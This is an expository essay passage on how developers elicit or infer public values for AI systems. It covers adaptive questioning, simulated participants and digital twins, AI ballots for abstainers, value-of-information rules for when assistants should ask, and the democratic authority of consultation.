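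Satisfaction scores would not reveal whether an interviewer had gently steered someone. After Anthropic's trial interviews with 1,250 professionals, 97 percent felt that the conversation had captured their thoughts well, but people who had been steered might well feel the same. A better test would randomly assign people to interviewers that offer opposite examples, then compare their answers to the same questions a week later.

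### Harder questions and early stopping

The main limit of adaptive methods is that fewer questions can mean harder ones. Asking someone which of two patients should get a kidney adds little information if the software can already predict that they will choose the one with more years to gain. The most informative questions are those whose answers it cannot predict, often because the two patients seem almost equally deserving. People find these questions hardest and answer them least consistently. Ten close comparisons at 20 seconds each take as long as 20 easy ones at ten seconds each, and are probably more tiring.

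Adaptive methods also use early answers to choose later questions, which causes problems if people are still making up their minds. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, ran simulations of people whose moral preferences settled only after several comparisons. Some of these simulated people simplified their decision rule, some made it more complex and others replaced it. When the cases had few features, one of the two adaptive methods recovered quickly and still beat random questions. When the cases had many features and the change was drastic, both methods did the same as random questions or worse.

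In the same simulations, adaptive questions were no better than random ones when the assumed form of people's values was badly wrong. For example, software may model a person as adding up points for each feature when their actual rule is that anyone who has waited five years goes first. Occasional inconsistency on close cases did less harm, and one adaptive method still needed fewer questions than random selection.

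Software that stops when it can predict a person's answers may stop before the person has thought the matter through. A parent could answer the three questions about children and chatbots in half a minute and arrive at 16. The software would stop there because the answers were consistent. Ten minutes later, the parent might remember a 13-year-old nephew who uses a chatbot to practise French, and change their mind.

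Asking a few random questions at the start would give people time to get used to the subject, and a few more later would help show whether the software had got their values wrong. At the end, the organiser could test the result with an awkward case, such as the nephew. If the person then wants to change an earlier answer, the questions should continue.

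## Inferring values instead of asking

An organiser can also estimate people's answers from what they have already said or done, which takes no more of their time. But the most accurate estimates rely on long interviews or surveys conducted earlier, and people may never learn what the software inferred about them.

### Learning from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, which is a score for each outcome, and searches for the behaviour that scores highest. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the reverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The input is a record of someone's choices in various situations, and the output is a reward that would make those choices the best available. For example, if a user keeps asking a chatbot to shorten its answers, the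 software might infer that the user values brevity.

More than one reward fits any record of a person's behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every choice equally good. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that best separates the person's behaviour from the alternatives. Watching the same person in more situations can also narrow the possibilities.

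However, watching for longer does not reveal which choices were mistakes. A father who loses every game of draughts to his daughter may be trying to win and playing badly, or he may be losing on purpose. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone is not enough to separate what people want from how well they pursue it, even if we prefer the simplest explanation. Somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake, for example by assuming that people did not want the things they later regret, and that is a value judgement.

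People's mistakes are less of a problem when the software models them correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates people with known flaws, such as shortsightedness, and concludes that irrationality can both hurt and help. It can help because someone who errs more often on close pairs of answers reveals how far apart the answers are, while someone who never errs chooses the better answer every time, however small the difference, and so reveals only which is better.

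A more ordinary error is to mistake habit for preference. Suppose a chatbot has a swearing filter that is on by default, and 70 out of every 100 users leave it on. If 50 of those 70 never open the settings, only 20 users chose to keep the filter, while 30 turned it off. A developer who treated every setting as a preference would conclude that most users want the filter, even though 60 percent of those who made a choice rejected it.

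A choice can also reflect a lack of options. An office worker may use a chatbot every day even though it lectures them, because their employer pays for no other. Their usage data would look much like that of someone who enjoys the lectures.

### Models of voters

A statistical model can use a few of someone's past choices to predict how they would vote in new cases. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built such models for 1,303,778 visitors to Moral Machine, a website where people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The visitors made about 18.3 million choices, or 14 each.

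For each visitor, software estimated how much weight they gave to 23 features of an outcome, such as the number of people, their ages and whether they were crossing legally. Adding up the weights gives each outcome a score. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores sets the chance of choosing one over the other:

probability of choosing A over B = Φ(A's score − B's score)

Φ converts the gap into a probability using the bell curve. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 84 percent and a gap of 2 gives 98 percent. The researchers then averaged everyone's weights into a single set, so that a car could choose in a split second without running 1.3 million models.

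The single set of averaged weights gave the same outcome as the separate models in 98.2 percent of tests with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. But these tests compare models with other models, so they do not show whether a visitor's model matches how the visitor would vote. Fourteen choices are also not many for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with only ten features, the models found the group's preferred outcome 84.3 percent of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4 percent after 100.

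Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of answers and point to later work that reduced it by assuming that people's weights are similar. This assumption improves predictions overall, but it also makes the model of an unusual person more like everyone else's.

Averaging can also give more influence to people who answer consistently. Suppose 60 percent of voters favour A with a gap of 1, so they choose it 84 percent of the time, and 40 percent favour B with a gap of 2, so they choose A only 2 percent of the time. If they all voted, A would win with 0.6 × 84 + 0.4 × 2 = 51 percent. But the average gap is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the averaged model chooses B. A large gap means that someone nearly always makes the same choice, which may be because they feel strongly or because they look at only one feature. In the kidney studies, the most consistent people tended to weigh the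 fewest features, so a model like this could favour them over people who considered more.

Models of voters predict their choices much better when the voters answer more questions. Some of the same researchers helped build a system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many compared up to 100 pairs, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy. At 20 seconds a pair, 100 comparisons take 33 minutes. It is reasonable to ask this of people who run a food charity, but few passing visitors to a website would agree.

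### Simulated participants

A simulated participant is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a particular person or group would. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the idea to Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a model given people's demographic details could reproduce overall patterns in American political surveys. However, *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) cites evidence that simulated populations match real ones in average opinion but vary far less.

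Sensible guesses about individuals can produce this lack of variety. Suppose that in every demographic group, 60 percent of people support a rule and 40 percent oppose it. The best guess for any one person is then "support", and a model that always makes this guess will be right for 60 percent of people. But its guesses, taken together, will show everyone supporting the rule.

Giving the model much more information about each person can make simulations more individual. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also took surveys, played economic games for real money and repeated the main measures two weeks later. The researchers have since rerun the simulations with a 2026 model, Claude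 Opus 5.5. The table gives the accuracy of each method on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

| Basis for predicting a person's answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| The person's survey answers | 69.3% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
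| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person's answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic details were almost useless for telling individuals apart, improving on guessing the most common answer by only about one point. The interview and survey together closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and how consistently people gave the same answers themselves.

Published figures for such simulations often look higher because researchers divide accuracy by people's own consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the scores from the earlier version of Park's study as 0.83 for interviews and 0.74 for demographics alone. On the newer data, always giving the most common answer would score 59.3 ÷ 79.5 = 0.75 without any information about the individual, so 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds.

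The extra information did not improve predictions in the economic games, which tested how people shared money and whether they trusted others. The simulations made from interviews and surveys were no closer to people's choices than guessing the average choice for each game. This matters for value elicitation because generosity and trust are values too, and people's accounts of themselves did not help predict how they would act when money was at stake.

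### A harder test

The best evidence against relying on simulations is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). A digital twin is a simulated participant made from one real person's data. Each twin had that person's answers to more than 500 questions, which took people an average of 145 minutes to complete. The researchers invited the same people to 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and compared their answers with the twins' on 164 measures.

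The twins scored 0.748 on a scale where 1 means that the twin always gave the person's exact answer. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. So the other 500 or so answers barely improved the twins' accuracy.

The extra answers helped more with predicting who would answer higher or lower than others. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers rose from 0.15 with demographics alone to 0.20 with all the data, which is still weak. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 measures.

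Peng and colleagues got similar results with other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A better model may still explain part of the difference from the new version of Park's study, but the questions probably explain more. Park's simulations predicted social and political attitudes from interviews and surveys about related subjects, although the researchers removed overlapping questions. Peng's team tested its twins on situations unlike anything in their data. Asking how a chatbot should answer a user who wants to hide a debt from their spouse seems closer to Peng's test, because few people will have discussed anything like it in an interview about their lives.

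The twins were also more accepting than their human counterparts of algorithms that make hiring decisions, and they found targeted online advertising less intrusive. A company that polled digital twins about its chatbot might therefore underestimate people's concerns. Few tests use questions about AI itself, but *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, does. It checks how well models represent demographic groups against the project's own public dialogues.

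### Accuracy for minorities

Peng's twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. These are broadly the people developers can already reach most easily, so simulation could repeat the bias it was supposed to correct.

Park and colleagues found that more information reduced some of these differences but increased others. With demographic details alone, accuracy differed by 6.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups. With the interview and survey, that gap fell to 2.7 points, no larger than the gap in how consistently those groups answered the questions. The gap between political groups fell from 7.9 points to 5.2. But interviews alone doubled the gap between racial groups, from 1.8 points to 3.6, and the interview and survey together increased the gap by religious attendance from 2.7 points to 3.9.

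People who belong to several groups at once are even harder to simulate. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) reports that models use only one or two dimensions of such an identity. A model asked to answer as an elderly Muslim woman from a farming village might give an answer typical of elderly people or of Muslims, and miss what is specific to the combination.

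Several researchers who build simulations of survey respondents warn against using them to replace people. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) cautions that synthetic answers may distort minority views and must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions. According to *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), polling many different models cannot substitute for polling people, and simulations are most reliable when they draw on real answers from the same survey.

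### Where the burden went

The interviews for Park's simulations alone took about 2,100 hours, more than all PRISM participants spent combined, and the surveys and games took more time still. The people being simulated had to do this work beforehand.

An interview can still save time if organisers reuse it. Two hours of interviewing takes as long as answering 360 questions at 20 seconds each, so the interview would have to replace more than 360 answers per person to save time. Shorter interviews might be enough. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. The remaining fifth is equivalent to 24 minutes of interviewing, or the time it takes to answer 72 questions. However, random pieces of a long interview touch on more subjects than a real 24-minute interview could, so a real one may lose more accuracy.

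Another way to save effort is to let the software answer only when it is confident. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested this with digital twins of crowdworkers. The twins answered 51.1 percent of questions and passed the rest back to the person. On a seven-point scale, their answers were off by an average of 0.97 points, about the distance from "neutral" to "slightly agree". An error of that size might be acceptable in market research, but it could reverse a close vote on a rule. The questions left for people may also be the difficult ones, in which case answering half as many would save less than half the effort.

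### AI ballots for people who abstain

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, tested whether simulated ballots could stand in for people who do not vote. Their main data came from the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents voted in 2023 on how to spend 50,000 francs on local projects, such as a herb garden or a children's disco. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports that 1,703 of the 14,310 eligible people voted, or 12 percent. Each voter divided ten points among at least three of 33 projects. The researchers also used a practice vote on five imaginary projects and survey data from three American presidential elections.

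Researchers gave six language models each voter's characteristics and asked the models to fill in a ballot. To measure consistency, they took pairs of options where the voter preferred one to the other and checked whether the AI ballot showed the same preference. Consistency was 84.5 percent in the American elections, which had two candidates. It fell to 28 percent in votes on five projects and 5.7 percent in votes on 33.

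The models in the American study knew each voter's party and ideology, which makes the result less surprising. The figure of 5.7 percent is very low. If it is the share of a voter's preferences that the AI ballot reproduced, a ballot with three projects picked at random would score higher, at about 8.5 percent. The models' choices were also only about 70 to 75 percent consistent between ballot formats, compared with 97 percent for people's choices. All six models are much weaker than the best of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

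These errors affected the group's decision less than they affected individual ballots, especially under equal shares, the rule Aarau used. This rule gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it from their parts. Under equal shares and a similar rule, the winners from AI ballots were on average 69.9 percent consistent with the winners from human ballots. Consistency was much lower under the usual rule, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out.

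Much of this result comes from the voting rule, equal shares, rather than from the models. Cheap projects need few supporters under this rule, so they tend to win no matter who votes. When the researchers removed a random 80 percent of voters and added no AI ballots, about 83 percent of the original winners still won. That figure and the one for simulated ballots measure slightly different things, but they suggest that a fifth of the real ballots preserved the original outcome better than a complete set of simulated ones.

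Majumdar and colleagues then tested mixtures of real and simulated ballots. They could not use people who had really abstained, because nobody knows how those people would have voted. Instead, they took 252 voters with full survey data and identified those who resembled typical abstainers, including 126 with low engagement. They removed these people's ballots, put AI ballots in their place and measured how much of the original result came back:

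recovery = (consistency with AI ballots − consistency without them) ÷ (1 − consistency without them)

For example, if the result is 60 percent consistent without the missing voters and 80 percent consistent when AI ballots are added, recovery is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 50 percent. A negative figure would mean the AI ballots made the result less consistent.

AI ballots helped most when they replaced people with low engagement. Under equal shares, ballots for 94 of the 126 recovered up to 50 percent more of the lost consistency than ballots for randomly chosen voters. They also helped when they replaced people with weak digital skills or little trust in institutions. On average, the AI ballots restored 1.7 winning projects and removed one that should have lost, a useful but modest change in a vote on 33 projects.

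AI ballots added little when they replaced active voters, whose choices the models could not estimate well. In the practice vote, the equal shares rule gave the same result with or without the likely abstainers, so there was no lost result for AI ballots to restore.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the "abstainers" had all voted and completed two surveys. They may have been less engaged than other voters, but the other 88 percent of Aarau did not take part. A model would have less data on those people, and they may differ from voters in ways that no survey of voters can reveal.

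### OpenAI's automated proposals

OpenAI's 2025 exercise also relied on inference, because participants ranked responses without commenting on the Model Spec. The company tried two ways of turning the rankings into changes to the Spec.

In the fully automated loop, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the cases where participants' rankings differed from those of the Model Spec Ranker, the model that ranked responses according to the Spec. The reasoning model then proposed a change to the Spec's text. The ranker reranked the responses under the new text, and the loop kept changes that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the human-first loop, a researcher read participants' answers and proposed changes, and a reasoning model judged whether the participants' written reasons supported the changes.

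OpenAI found that the researcher in the human-first loop noticed things the automated loop missed. For example, the researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read everything if OpenAI consulted many more people, which is the main argument for automating the work.

The automated loop has the same difficulty as inverse reinforcement learning, because different rules can explain the same ranking. Suppose most people rank a blunt answer about astrology first. They may like frankness, prefer short answers or dislike astrology. A rule based on any of these preferences would bring the ranker closer to people's ranking, but the three rules would give different results when a user asks about prayer. More rankings could rule out some explanations if they include prompts for which the explanations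 predict different rankings.

The same ranker both identified the disagreements and tested the solutions, so if it misread a passage in the Spec, the loop might "correct" a rule that participants would have accepted. OpenAI acknowledges that the results depend on which model does the ranking. The ranker agreed with participants about 80 percent of the time, and the loop worked on the rest, where a misreading by the ranker looks the same as a real disagreement.

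OpenAI admits that participants never confirmed the final proposals and that they judged each case without weighing one principle against another. For example, someone might rank a permissive answer about erotica first without considering how the same rule would affect children. Staff considered such risks and made the trade-offs in the internal review, without giving participants a chance to say whether they would have made them differently.

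### What inference costs people

Inference saves people time but can take away some of their control over how their opinions are used. Organisations can use personal data for purposes that people never considered. Moral Machine's designers wanted to learn how people make ethical decisions, and Noothigattu and colleagues later realised they could use the same answers to automate those decisions. A visitor who clicked through 13 dilemmas out of curiosity might have answered more carefully, or not at all, if they had known this. The problem is greater with interviews like Park's, which covered subjects such as family history and arrests. *Synthetic Personalities* identifies records that companies already hold, including those from loyalty schemes, as a source for future digital twins. Few people who join a loyalty scheme for the discounts expect their data to be used to simulate their political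 views.

An organisation can also attribute an opinion to someone who does not hold it. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI agent that interviews them, keeps notes and joins discussions while they are away. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike (average similarity score 0.75) than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (0.65). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive.

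The agents' opinions seem to partly reflect what the language model would generate about the subject by default. However, similar opinions are not necessarily wrong, and only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews. A user with an unusual view would be harmed most, because the agent might replace it with a conventional one and sign it on their behalf.

Habermolt lets users edit or withdraw anything their agent has written. Low and colleagues contrast this with ordinary simulations, in which people cannot see or correct what a model says for them. But checking takes time too. The site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, or about 15 each. A weekly email showed each user one action that might misrepresent them, but someone who wanted to be sure of their record would have to read all of their agent's opinions, which is some of the work the agent was meant to save.

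People who are never asked also miss the chance to reconsider. Some people changed an opinion during the interviews about kidney allocation. A simulation based on their earlier answers would have repeated their old opinions, perhaps for years. Being asked can also help people discover that they have an opinion. Someone who has never thought about whether a chatbot should comfort a grieving child may begin to care about it when asked, but inferring their answer would not prompt them to think about it.

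### The case for speaking for the absent

Defenders of inference can reply that without it, people who do not take part have no say. Many of them have good reasons for staying away, such as work or childcare, and a developer will choose rules for its chatbot whether or not they take part. Leaving them out isn't neutral either, because an organiser who presents volunteers' answers as public opinion assumes that everyone else thinks the same way.

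This is a good argument for some form of inference, but simulation helps only if it is accurate enough. In the earlier self-selection example, 58.75 percent of volunteers supported the rule, compared with 51 percent of the 8,720 people who declined and 52 percent overall. Adding simulated answers for those who declined would improve the overall estimate only if simulated support came within about eight points of 51 percent.

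The errors in published tests are often larger than this. Peng's twins missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical question, or about 18 points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. For Park's simulations, the same conversion gives about 16 points with demographic details and eight with the interview and survey. Only the most detailed simulations would be near the required accuracy, but they rely on two-hour interviews, which people who decline to take part have not given.

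Simulations can be useful in a more modest role by raising arguments that nobody in the room has thought of. Fulay and Roy (2025) tried this in *The Empty Chair*, with a student assembly on making a university campus more sustainable. The 19 delegates had volunteered and were mostly keen environmentalists. Software used their discussions to generate fictional people whom the policies might affect, such as the owner of a small local business worried about costs. Delegates said this helped them discuss missing perspectives, and they added questions about small businesses to their list for a panel of experts.

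An invented shopkeeper can be useful in this role even if it is inaccurate, because the delegates can judge its argument for themselves and its view isn't counted as a vote. But one delegate warned that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". That could happen if organisers used it as a reason not to invite real shopkeepers.

Some people also choose not to take part. Majumdar and colleagues argue for AI ballots only for people who would like to vote but face barriers, and accept that people who abstain deliberately may not want a simulated ballot. Someone who refuses to advise a company because they distrust it could reasonably object if the company simulated their advice. An organiser's records will rarely show whether a person was too busy to reply or had decided not to.

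## When to ask and when to infer

Decision theory, the study of choosing under uncertainty, offers a rule for when to ask people and when to infer their answers. A developer should ask when the value of information exceeds the total cost of asking, including the cost to participants. The value of information is how much better a decision should turn out, on average, if someone answers a question before the developer decides.

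### What an answer is worth

Suppose a developer has to choose between two default settings, A and B. It infers from people's behaviour that there is an 80 percent chance that most users prefer A. A wrong choice would cause a loss of 100 units. The units can be anything, as long as the burden of asking is measured in the same ones.

Without asking, the developer should choose A, which gives an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20. A perfect answer would remove that loss, so no consultation about this choice can be worth more than 20.

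Real answers are imperfect. If a consultation gets the right result 90 percent of the time, the developer who follows it has an expected loss of 10, so the answer is worth 10. If it is right only 80 percent of the time, the answer is worth nothing, because following it is no better than trusting the inference. For two options, and an answer that is equally reliable whichever option people prefer:

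value of an answer = cost of a wrong choice × (accuracy of the answer − confidence in the inference)

If the answer is less accurate than the inference, the developer should ignore it and its value is zero.

Fatigue therefore counts against asking twice. In this example, the tired panel gives worse answers and also finds the questions more of a burden.

| | Rested panel | Tired panel |
|---|---|---|
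| Accuracy of the answer | 95% | 85% |
| Value of the answer | 15 | 5 |
| Cost of asking | 4 | 8 |
| Net benefit | 11 | −3 |

If each unit is £1,000, a perfect answer is worth £20,000 and one that is right 90 percent of the time is worth £10,000. Paying PRISM's participants for their time would have cost about £14,700, so a consultation of that size would be worth paying for only if it were right more than about 95 percent of the time.

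The decision to ask also depends on whose costs the developer counts. Suppose an answer is worth 10 to the company, and asking costs the company 2 and unpaid volunteers 12 in time and effort. The company gains 8, but the company and volunteers together lose 4. A company that relies on volunteers will tend to ask too many questions unless it counts their time as if it were paying for it.

An answer also has no value if it cannot change the decision. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) illustrates this with a software agent that has to give something up to learn how good each step of a route is. If the route runs straight for several steps and then forks, the agent should seek information only about the fork, because it has to take the other steps anyway. If the route forks at the start, all the information is useful, because every later step matters to the choice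 of branch. By this reasoning, a consultation that a company has already decided to ignore has no value as evidence, however carefully people answer, which supports Marci Harris's complaint about consultations with no binding effect.

### Assistants that count the cost of a question

AI assistants face a smaller version of the same choice between asking and inferring whenever a request is ambiguous. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that applies the rule, which they trace to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) and Ronald Howard (1966). For each possible question, the assistant predicts the answers, estimates how much they would improve its final choice, and subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value and stops when no question has a positive one.

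This makes the assistant ask more questions when more is at stake. In one test, guessing an animal correctly earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease correctly earned 10, while the penalty for each question was the same. The assistant kept asking about the disease for several rounds after an assistant with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, but it did worse when the penalty for asking was high. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, lower than the 0 an assistant would have scored by never asking. The method had presumably overestimated how much the answers would help. An organiser could make the same mistake by assuming that tired people answer as well as rested ones. Dong and colleagues also apply the same penalty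 to every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. If the penalty rose as people tired, the assistant should stop sooner.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) treat the choice between asking and inferring as an assistance game, in which an assistant and a user share a goal but only the user knows what it is. They tested their system on planning household tasks, such as cooking an omelet for someone who wants non-dairy milk but hasn't said so. It satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a system specially trained to ask questions, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It did about six points better than an assistant that always asked.

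The researchers penalized each question by only one two-thousandth of the highest possible score, so these gains did not come from a heavy penalty. The system mostly stopped asking because it expected further answers to add little. It also had examples of other users' full preferences. Without these examples, it satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly the same as always asking, but with an eleventh of the questions. So part of the improvement came from inferring one person's wishes from what others want. A language model simulated the users, so the results don't reflect any annoyance real people might feel at being questioned.

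The exact value of asking a question is often impossible to calculate. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that must pay to see how well they have done. Even when the agent only chooses repeatedly among a few options with unknown payoffs, the calculation is intractable, so the paper uses rules of thumb.

An answer may be worth nothing alone but a good deal when combined with another. In the example of the two settings, suppose two separate panels are each right 80 percent of the time. If one panel chooses B, the odds between A and B become even, and the developer has no reason to switch from A. If both choose B, which happens 16 percent of the time, the odds become four to one in favour of B and the developer should switch. Consulting both panels therefore cuts the expected loss by 9.6, but a developer who valued one panel at a time would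 never consult the first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their system has this limitation because it looks only one question ahead.

### The authority of being asked

The rule treats an answer only as evidence about what people want. If software could predict every vote perfectly, asking would have no value, and following the rule would mean cancelling elections. Most of us would object even if we trusted the software completely, because an election also lets voters give or refuse the winner permission to govern. Similarly, a neighbour who takes someone's car after correctly guessing that the owner would have agreed to lend it has still taken it without permission.

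*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) lists three common justifications for democracy: it makes the use of power legitimate, it shares power in a way that respects people's moral equality and protects them from domination, and it can produce better decisions. The value of information measures only the third. A developer that sets a chatbot's political defaults has some power over what millions of people read, and it keeps all of that power even if it correctly guesses what they want.

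The rule also assumes that people already have a preference to discover. Dong and colleagues model a user's goals as a hidden state that questions reveal but do not change. That is reasonable for booking a flight, but being asked a moral question can lead people to form or change a view, as it did in the interviews about kidney allocation. A system might correctly infer what someone would say today but miss what they would conclude after an hour's discussion.

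Adding a fixed bonus for asking would not repair the rule, since a company could collect the bonus by consulting people and ignoring them. Whether being asked confers authority depends on what happens to the answer. Ovadya and colleagues distinguish levels of shared power, starting from a company that decides alone:

- The public's answers inform the company, which interprets them as it likes.
- The public produces a finished decision, which the company applies unless it amends or vetoes it through a process set in advance.
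- The public's decision is binding, as long as it is feasible.
- Certain events, such as a planned release, automatically start a binding process.
- The public also controls when and how such processes happen.

Most consultations about AI only inform the company. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses from Collective Constitutional AI to train a model it released, so the project had a little more influence than its research model suggests. But Anthropic chose the clause, so the public had little authority over the released model.

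### The case against asking about everything

Frequent consultation gives more influence to people with spare time. Suppose a company consults 1,000 users 50 times a year. Fifty of them have time to answer 40 times each, and the other 950 answer once each. Those 50 users provide 2,000 of the 2,950 answers, so 5 percent of the people give 68 percent of the answers. Although everyone receives the same invitations, the result is far from the moral equality that democracy is supposed to respect.

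Answers people give when they are tired also lend little authority to the rules based on them. Someone who approves a chatbot's thirtieth rule just to reach the end has consented only in the weak sense that people consent to terms of service they haven't read. The company can still cite their vote as support, so a careless consultation may be worse than none. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving more power to a poor process, such as one whose participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, can bind an organisation to a poor decision.

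People often choose not to be asked. Residents who elect a mayor don't expect a phone call about every bus stop. Low and colleagues begin their case for AI representatives with the point that people have limited attention for deliberation. But unlike the mayor, whom residents chose and can remove, the software that infers their opinions is unelected.

The argument from authority is therefore strongest for a few important decisions that the public can change. It gives little reason to ask people about hundreds of minor ones, and asking about those uses up the attention that the important decisions need.

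### What the public prefers

In November 2025, Stanford's lab held the Industry-Wide Forum with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Its 503 participants, from the United States and India, discussed AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, they preferred agents that adapt to a user's culture over standardized ones, and wanted agents to learn about that culture from the user instead of inferring it from location or language. For example, an agent booking dinner in Delhi can easily guess the user's culture wrong if it knows only the city.

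The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also reports that participants preferred agents to ask about norms. Neither account gives a percentage, so readers cannot tell whether a narrow majority or nearly everyone preferred this. The participants had agreed to spend hours answering questions about AI. People who find questions tiresome were less likely to take part, and they are the most likely to want an agent that acts without asking.

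Other surveys found similar preferences. CDDRL reports that participants in the 2024 forum preferred an AI that asks clarifying questions before producing anything. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, which surveyed more than 1,000 people, about eight in ten preferred systems that ask permission in high-stakes situations, such as handling money, even if this makes them slower. But all these people had agreed to answer questions, so they may mind them less than others do. Waiting is also a different burden from answering, since someone may be happy for an agent to take an extra minute but not to interrupt them six times. The project acknowledges in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that more oversight takes more effort.

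Wrong assumptions about culture seem to be common, at least over time. In a survey by the AI company Cohere (2026), 63 percent of participants reported that AI had violated their cultural norms at least once. The rate per conversation could still be low. If one conversation in 300 violates someone's norms, about 63 percent of people will have experienced a violation after 300 conversations.

An agent can reduce the burden by asking once and remembering the answer. Suppose a wrong guess about someone's customs burdens them twice as much as a question does, and the agent guesses wrong a tenth of the time. Knowing the answer then saves them, on average, a fifth of the burden of a question per conversation, so asking is worthwhile only if they have more than five conversations.

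### Combining the two

A developer can infer most answers and ask only where uncertainty and stakes justify it. Neither uncertainty nor high stakes is enough alone, because the value of a perfect answer is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause. The table assumes that asking causes a loss of 5.

| Confidence in the inference | Cost of a wrong choice | Value of a perfect answer | Worth asking? |
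|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 4 | No |
| 80% | 100 | 20 | Yes |
| 99% | 1,000 | 10 | Yes |

Asking people only when the software is unsure saves the most effort, but it fails when the software is confident and wrong. Suppose the software reports 95 percent confidence but is right only 75 percent of the time, and a mistake would do 100 units of harm. Getting a perfect answer from a person then appears to prevent 5 units of harm on average, but actually prevents 25. Dong and colleagues found that their models' stated confidence was less reliable for medical diagnosis, where mistakes matter more, than for guessing animals. Simulated participants also tend to be less accurate for some minorities. A developer should therefore put some questions to a few randomly chosen people even when the software seems sure.

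A system can also infer an answer and let people confirm or veto it. Checking a proposal usually takes less effort than producing one, and corrections provide information too. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct the assistant afterwards, their system asked fewer questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections also fell.

Silence is hard to interpret. Suppose an inference is wrong for 20 people in 100, and half of those notice and object. The other ten have a setting they do not want, but appear in the records as having accepted it. Requiring people to confirm avoids this error but brings back some of the burden. A veto suits settings that people can see and easily reverse. This veto belongs to the public, unlike the one described by Ovadya and colleagues, which lets the company overrule the public.

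The developer can also survey a small random sample of users and use the answers to correct the inference. Suppose software predicts that 60 percent of all users support a rule. The developer asks 400 of them. The software had predicted 61 percent support in this group, but only 52 percent support the rule. The prediction was nine points too high, so the corrected estimate for all users is 60 − 9 = 51 percent.

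The benefit depends on how well the software predicts individuals' answers. If it is right about 80 percent of the 400 people, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of 4.3 points, compared with 4.9 for the sample alone. Getting the same improvement without the software would take about 120 more participants. If it is right about only 60 percent of them, the margin grows to 6.1 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the software and report the 52 percent. The method also works only if the 400 are typical, so self-selection can still bias the estimate.

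### Tone, politics and a small minority

It makes sense for a chatbot to infer from how someone writes whether to be chatty or brief, and to change its tone if they object. Asking 100 million users a five-second question would take about 139,000 hours of their time, and a wrong guess does each of them very little harm. Nobody needs to authorise the tone of another person's conversation, so the argument from authority barely applies. Forms of address may deserve an exception, since a German speaker who expects the formal "Sie" could find "du" rude, and the chatbot would only need to ask once if it remembered the answer.

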